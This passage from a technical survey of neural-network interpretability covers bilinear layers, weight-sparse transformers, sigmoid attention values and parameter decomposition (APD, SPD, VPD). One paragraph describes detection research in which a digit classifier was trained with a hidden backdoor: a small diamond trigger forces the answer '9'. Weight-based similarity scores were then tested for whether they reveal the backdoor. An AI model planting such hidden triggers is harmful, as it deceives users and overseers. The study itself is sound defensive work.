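Writing the output in terms of the original input quickly becomes impractical as bilinear layers are stacked. One layer computes polynomials of degree two, and each further layer doubles the degree, so three layers reach degree eight. If the input has 256 dimensions, a full table of degree-eight coefficients for a single output has 256⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

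Attention adds more combinations. Sharkey expanded the expression for a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear MLP. Each of the MLP's two linear maps can receive input directly from the token or through any head. With 12 heads, this gives 13 × 13 = 169 kinds of term, even when the attention patterns are treated as fixed.

Sometimes a network's simple structure is visible only across all its layers. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained stacks of one to four bilinear layers to read house numbers from photographs. The stacks reached accuracies of 83.8 to 86.5 percent, about two percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth. The team measured how many of the 256 dimensions between layers matter in the three-layer network. The network seemed to use between 83 and 229 of them when judged from one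 layer's weights at a time, but between 2 and 13 when judged by their effect on the final output.

Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, which made the last layer's eigenvectors easy to trace back to the image. This tracing is unlikely to be as easy in a language model, and the team expects deeper networks with more complex interactions to be harder to interpret.

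Researchers can also use the algebra to compare whole networks without writing out the huge tables. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate a cosine similarity between two networks built entirely from bilinear operations, working layer by layer and using only the weights. The score is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor.

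They tested the weight-based score on a hidden backdoor by training a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96 percent of the time. To see whether a similarity measure could detect it, they compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor was added, and calculated how much more alike checkpoints were within each group than between the groups. The difference was 0.09 for a measure based on outputs for clean images, 0.24 for the weight-based score, and 0.43 for the weight-based score applied only to the part of the network that computes the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires already knowing about the diamond.

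This can reveal behaviour that ordinary test data would miss. But the score compares only functions, so two networks that compute the same polynomial by different sequences of steps would get a perfect 1. The score therefore can't establish mechanistic faithfulness as Olah defines it.

### Transformers with almost no weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the transformer's usual operations but remove most of its connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The sparsity gives the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating it would fill in the zeros in the weight matrices.

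The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still solved it with all other nodes fixed at their average values. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. At equal prediction loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Removing a circuit's nodes while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on its task.

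For closing a string with the right quotation mark, the circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. The copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

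The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they can't be doing much else.

A circuit for nested lists measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. On long nested lists, the full model did close one bracket instead of two, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

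*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed its tests, far more than in ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models have much greater drawbacks than bilinear layers. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and the more complex ones still contained polysemantic nodes.

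### Attention values that act as detectors

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, makes a smaller change to attention. Like the residual stream, a head's value vector normally has no privileged basis. Oskin passes the value through a sigmoid:

v = sigmoid(W_V x)

This keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1 and gives the vector a privileged basis, so each coordinate can detect one property of the token. Training penalties push the coordinates towards 0 or 1 and, in some versions, make them active in fewer contexts. The head can still write anything to the stream. An earlier version forced heads to write recognisable words, and their values collapsed to constants that only reproduced overall word frequencies.

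In five versions with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the value coordinates became selective detectors. The share rose to between 70 and 95 percent in the deepest layers. All five performed close to an ordinary model, except that the simplest design had higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on one benchmark. But Oskin trained each version only once, and a selective coordinate can still be polysemantic.

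Oskin also combined a variant of this attention with MLPs built from logical operations such as "A and B". Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the combined model predicts "worst" using a unit that joins a detector for superlatives with one for negation. This unit is easy to read, but standard tools found separate neurons for superlatives and negative words behind the same prediction in an ordinary model. The attention values in the combined model's early layers became constant, so the new design explains little about those layers.

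### Do these results apply to the models people use?

This work concerns specially designed networks, so knowing the units of a bilinear transformer doesn't reveal those of a SwiGLU model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated MLPs remain the default in deployed models, so using a bilinear layer normally requires training a model from scratch.

One answer is to change the models people use. This is at least plausible for bilinear layers, which have had only small drawbacks so far. Riggs adds that small, specialised models could be worth using wherever reliability matters more than broad ability. Switching to weight-sparse models isn't plausible, because Gao and colleagues themselves expect them never to approach the efficiency of ordinary models.

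Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial networks are worth studying even if nobody deploys them, because researchers can use them to check ideas with exact calculations. This is a good use for them, since if an interpretability method fails on a network that researchers can analyze exactly, there is little reason to trust it on a harder one. Success is less informative because the network's design may have made the problem easier.

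*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) also applies bilinear units to the activations of an ordinary model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Each unit is a weighted sum of squared readings, which can represent a curved or clustered group of activations that an SAE would split into many features. For example, one unit places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Individual units agreed only 15 to 50 percent across different sparsity penalties, but the overall subspace agreed more than 90 percent at similar penalties. The units borrow the algebra of bilinear layers but contain no information about Qwen's own operations, and the team hasn't yet tested the effect of removing them.

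Gao and colleagues gave the most direct reply by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing four-layer ordinary one. Learned maps, called *bridges*, translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. Training requires that a computation can switch models at a bridge and still give the ordinary model's predictions. They then changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

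So the bridges can carry at least some concepts from one model to the other. It is harder to establish whether the ordinary model computes them by the same steps, because two models can represent the same thing at the same layer but compute it differently.

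## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

This doubt remains when researchers study an ordinary model through a sparse one, because the units belong to a different network. *Parameter decomposition* avoids it by splitting the weights of the model under study into pieces that add up to the original weights. This is the strictest of the four kinds of matching. Any selection of the pieces gives a possible setting of the network's weights, so researchers can run it with the original attention and neurons. The units therefore match the network in functional form as well as in parameters.

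A network's weights can be split in many ways into pieces that add up to the original weights, such as by neuron or by singular vector. Parameter decomposition chooses among these splits by how the network uses its weights. On any one input, a few pieces should be enough to produce the output, and removing the others should make no difference.

### From toy models to a language model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. Suppose a model uses neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved, written as one long list, form a single vector in the space of all the model's parameters. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on text that requires the fact, while removing the vector should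 have no effect on other text.

Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), learns a set of such vectors. The vectors must sum to the original weights, each input should require as few of them as possible, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each vector contributes to the output, keeps a preset number with the highest estimates, and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, APD found five vectors, one for each feature.

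Each APD component is as large as the whole model, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. Researchers also have to guess how many components are active at once, and a wrong guess can give a wrong decomposition. In a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, APD split the matrix that follows the neurons into roughly one piece per function. Later work found that the network uses most of this matrix on every input, which makes the matrix a single mechanism with 50 dimensions.

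That later work, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), replaces the full-size vectors with *subcomponents*, which are rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. Small trained networks predict which subcomponents are needed for each input, and during training, these predictions are tested by removing random amounts of the others. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of its toy models more accurately than APD did and needed less tuning.

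*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to attention. In a toy transformer trained to perform induction, SPD found the expected two-step circuit. Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other linking Tiger Woods to golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents active on an athlete's name made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. But with so little data, most of the weights go unused, and a decomposition can use them to build a circuit that the original model doesn't have. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random selection of layers at a time.

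In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a whole language model except for its token embeddings. They call their method *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD).

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A vector as large as the model | A rank-one piece of one matrix | The same, plus a remainder |
| Finding the necessary units | Gradients and a preset number | A learned prediction | A learned prediction |
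| Checking the prediction | (none) | Random removal | Random and adversarial removal |

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent u_c v_cᵀ reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss, so together they always sum exactly to the original matrix. Training keeps Δ small and treats it as something the model should be able to work without.

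A separate network, the *causal importance function*, then gives every subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent at that position, and 0 means researchers should be able to remove any part of it without changing the output. Researchers train the function and the subcomponents together.

To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*:

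m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, it is 0.6. The remainder gets a mask too, with g fixed at 0. The masked model should make the same predictions as the original for every choice of r, and the KL divergence measures how far it falls short.

VPD can't try every choice, so it samples them in two ways. *Stochastic ablation* draws each r at random. *Adversarial ablation* uses gradients to search for the values of r that do the most damage. To save computing power, training carries these values over from one batch of text to the next and improves them by three steps each time. Random sampling alone was insufficient, because when the team trained without the adversarial search, it could still find masks that made the predictions worse than random guesses.

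The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

1. The *adversarial loss* is the KL divergence under the adversarial masks.
2. The *stochastic loss* is the KL divergence under random masks.
3. The *importance loss* adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the loss becomes more like a count of the active subcomponents.
4. The *frequency loss* is an extra penalty on subcomponents that many positions require.
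5. The *remainder loss* is the average squared size of the entries of Δ.

The frequency loss discourages a rank-one subcomponent from combining two unrelated mechanisms. If a subcomponent is needed at s positions, its penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). Ignoring the constant factor, a subcomponent that does two jobs, each at four different positions, has a penalty of 8 × 3.17 = 25.4. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job lowers the total to 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6. The importance loss is 8 in both cases, so it does not favor the split.

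### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose the correct output on some input is 5. Subcomponent A contributes 3, B contributes −3, and the rest of the network contributes 5. Removing A and B together leaves the output at 5, so a test that always removes both would make them look unnecessary. But removing only A gives 2, and removing only B gives 8, so the network depends on each of them. Anyone who relied on the first test and edited A alone could change the output unexpectedly. VPD also tests partial and separate removals, so it has to mark both as important.

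The same requirement discourages *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general unit into many narrow ones. Take a matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and suppose that (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are common inputs. A method that rewards sparsity might use two specialised pieces:

P = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and Q = (0.8, 0.6)(0.8, 0.6)ᵀ

Each piece copies its own input perfectly, so each input seems to require only one piece. But if Q stays on when the input is (1, 0), it adds 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), and the output is wrong. Two pieces along the axes don't have this problem, because on (1, 0) the second piece contributes nothing whether it is on or off. The input (0.8, 0.6) then requires both pieces, which is less sparse but matches how the matrix works.

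Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in 2025 by inserting such a matrix into the toy model with five features in two dimensions. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents but used two. A transcoder could have kept adding features for increasingly narrow groups of inputs.

### A model with 67 million parameters

The VPD team trained a four-layer language model on a large collection of text and code, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 of them, or about 2 percent, were active at each token position.

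The model's prediction loss depends on how much of the decomposition is switched on:

| What remains in the model | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its original training the model reached the same loss. Progress slows late in training, so even a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to 18 percent of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10 percent recovered with an SAE at one layer of GPT-4. VPD's result looks good given that it replaces nearly the whole model at once, but the two models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

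The causal importance function is a network whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The decomposition used about a quarter as much text as the model's original training, so by a rough count, training this function alone took about twice as much computing power as training the model. The function also takes the whole passage as input, including later tokens that the model can't use. After training, the subcomponents can run without this network, but it determines which ones count as active, and nobody has interpreted how.

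### VPD compared with transcoders

The team trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used each method to replace all four MLPs. VPD raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active units. This was true whether the team counted units per matrix, units per MLP output or active parameters.

But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's lead disappeared. The comparison then depended on what the replaced layers received as input. They can read the original model's activations, or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the loss rose:

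| | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both conditions. The transcoders trained with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which lowers the loss without describing the MLPs any better. VPD's stability is therefore a point in its favour, but some of it may come from the training procedure, since random masks expose VPD to many kinds of damaged input. A fairer comparison would use transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions.

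The methods scored similarly on interpretability. The test gave a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and the model had to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided that subcomponents with g below 0.1 counted as inactive. It did better than transcoders trained on the final predictions.

The number of subcomponents in use also stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 (counted with a different threshold from the 10,000 above) when the team varied the number available from half to four times the original. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

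The team's second piece of evidence is weaker. The team counted two units from different runs as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57 percent had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 percent of VPD subcomponents. But even between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and the most similar one in the other run was 0.48, so subcomponents often lack even one match and will rarely have two.

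Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on the same comparison between seeds, and cross-layer ones scored 0.61. This is a weakness if the aim is to find the network's own units. The team replies that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That is true of a matrix like the copying one, where any two perpendicular directions would work. Grouping subcomponents that act together should remove some of this freedom, but the groups also matched poorly, with a score of 0.32, perhaps partly because the team had not tuned the grouping carefully.

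### Attention subcomponents that span heads

VPD needs no special version for attention. The query weights of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single subcomponent can cover several heads. Each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

score_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_i) · (u_c · u_d) · (v_d · x_j)

Here c runs over query subcomponents and d over key subcomponents, and u_c and u_d are the parts that belong to this head. The sum has the same form as one over pairs of SAE features, but the directions come from splitting the head's weights. With rotary position encoding, the middle factor also depends on the distance between the tokens, so researchers can read from the weights whether a pair of subcomponents favours nearby or distant tokens.

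In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active at almost every position. In several of the six heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent changed average attention very little. The heads appear to read mostly different information from those tokens, which may be why the model uses several heads to attend to them.

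The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and". This interaction is stronger at longer distances, so it helps the heads find earlier boundaries in the text. A more selective pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair works mainly through one head and slightly through a second, and it often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

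These results show one behaviour spread over several heads and several behaviours sharing one head, but they do not clearly demonstrate attention superposition. Attention to the previous token is easy to see in individual heads, one of which gives that token about 60 percent of its attention weight. VPD's objective also favours subcomponents that span heads. If six heads always read the same direction, the objective penalises one shared subcomponent less than six separate ones. Removing the shared subcomponent will then affect all six heads, whether or not they perform a single function together.

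### A six-piece circuit and an edited model

VPD's masks also allow a strict test of small circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when everything else is removed found six. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make object pronouns more likely. With only these six left in, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

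An adversarial choice of masks for the other subcomponents lowers the probability to below 0.0005, so this explanation is readable but incomplete. Requiring robustness during the search increased the circuit to 150 subcomponents, and even then adversarial masks reduced the probability to 0.443. The six subcomponents are sufficient to promote "her", but they leave out whatever holds back competing predictions. The small circuit is also more confident than the full model, which is a warning sign. Other methods that look for the smallest sufficient circuit could easily have the same problem, because they usually remove everything outside the circuit at once.

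Researchers can also edit a model by hand because each subcomponent has separate read and write directions. The team found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but only slightly active on other colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

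The team compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that adjusts a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. These examples came from places where the subcomponent was active, so LoRA benefited from the decomposition too. The team describes the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent can be used to change a model's behaviour, but it gives no practical reason yet to prefer VPD where labelled examples are available.

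### How much robustness is enough?

The decomposition fails under a sufficiently thorough adversarial search:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A divergence of 0.83 is still substantial, because it means that tokens get less than half their original probability, on a geometric average weighted by the original model's predictions.

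Bushnaq and colleagues believe they can improve on this, but they don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every attack. Suppose 1,000 circuits are inactive on some input and each adds noise of either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 0.3. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises the total to about 5. The network isn't meaningfully using any of these circuits, yet requiring full robustness would mean counting them as important.

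Too little robustness is also a problem, because researchers want to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still explain the output on both inputs. This fails if switching on subcomponents that seem irrelevant to the first input changes the network's output on that input.

The team's tentative answer is that a decomposition is robust enough if the removals people will want to make in practice are unlikely to cause trouble on the relevant inputs. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents active on biology text and want the model to behave normally on everything else.

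This standard is sensible for editing, but it doesn't fully excuse the results in the table. The evaluation uses a single value of r for each subcomponent across a batch of 128 passages, so that the search has to find flaws that recur across many inputs. Noise on individual inputs is therefore a less convincing explanation for a divergence of 25. But the search tunes its values on the same passages it is scored on, so it would help to know whether those values also damage the model's predictions on new text.

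Scale is another limit, since the model is tiny by current standards and larger ones may need more adversarial steps and an even larger causal importance function. VPD also leaves part of the computation unexplained, because it identifies which pieces of the weights matter on an input but not how their effects combine inside the neurons' nonlinear functions.

### Do weights divide among mechanisms?

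All three methods assume that the weights are a sum of parts, each of which can carry out its own mechanism when other parts are missing. Critics doubt that this holds for networks that compute in superposition.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along unit vectors v_i that are 120 degrees apart, and a matrix multiplies every vector by 5. If each feature gets its own piece, 5 v_i v_iᵀ, then each piece multiplies its feature by 5, but the three pieces sum to a matrix that multiplies every vector by 7.5. Scaling each piece down by a third corrects the sum, but each piece then multiplies its own feature by only 3.33, and the other two pieces supply the remaining 1.67.

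Parameter decomposition would treat this matrix as a single two-dimensional mechanism, and even sceptics of the general assumption accept that in this case. Neurons shared by several mechanisms are more worrying. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from different mechanisms. When both are 1, the output is 1. Removing either input weight makes the output 0, so the output can't be divided into one part from a and another from b. This hardly matters if the two are rarely active together. But in superposition, many features add a little to each neuron's input, and removing their weights shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active.

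Some theoretical designs for computing in superposition have weights that divide cleanly, but researchers know of no trained network that works this way. Most of the toy models in which parameter decomposition succeeded are easy cases, where each weight belongs to a single mechanism. The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons probably doesn't compute in superposition, although it once looked like a harder test.

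The 67-million-parameter model's loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.84 under random masks, which is some indirect evidence that its weights divide at least approximately. The failure under adversarial masks is harder to interpret. Training may not have found the right pieces yet, or the model's weights may not divide into independent pieces at all. If the first explanation is right, better training should keep lowering the adversarial divergence without making many more subcomponents active.
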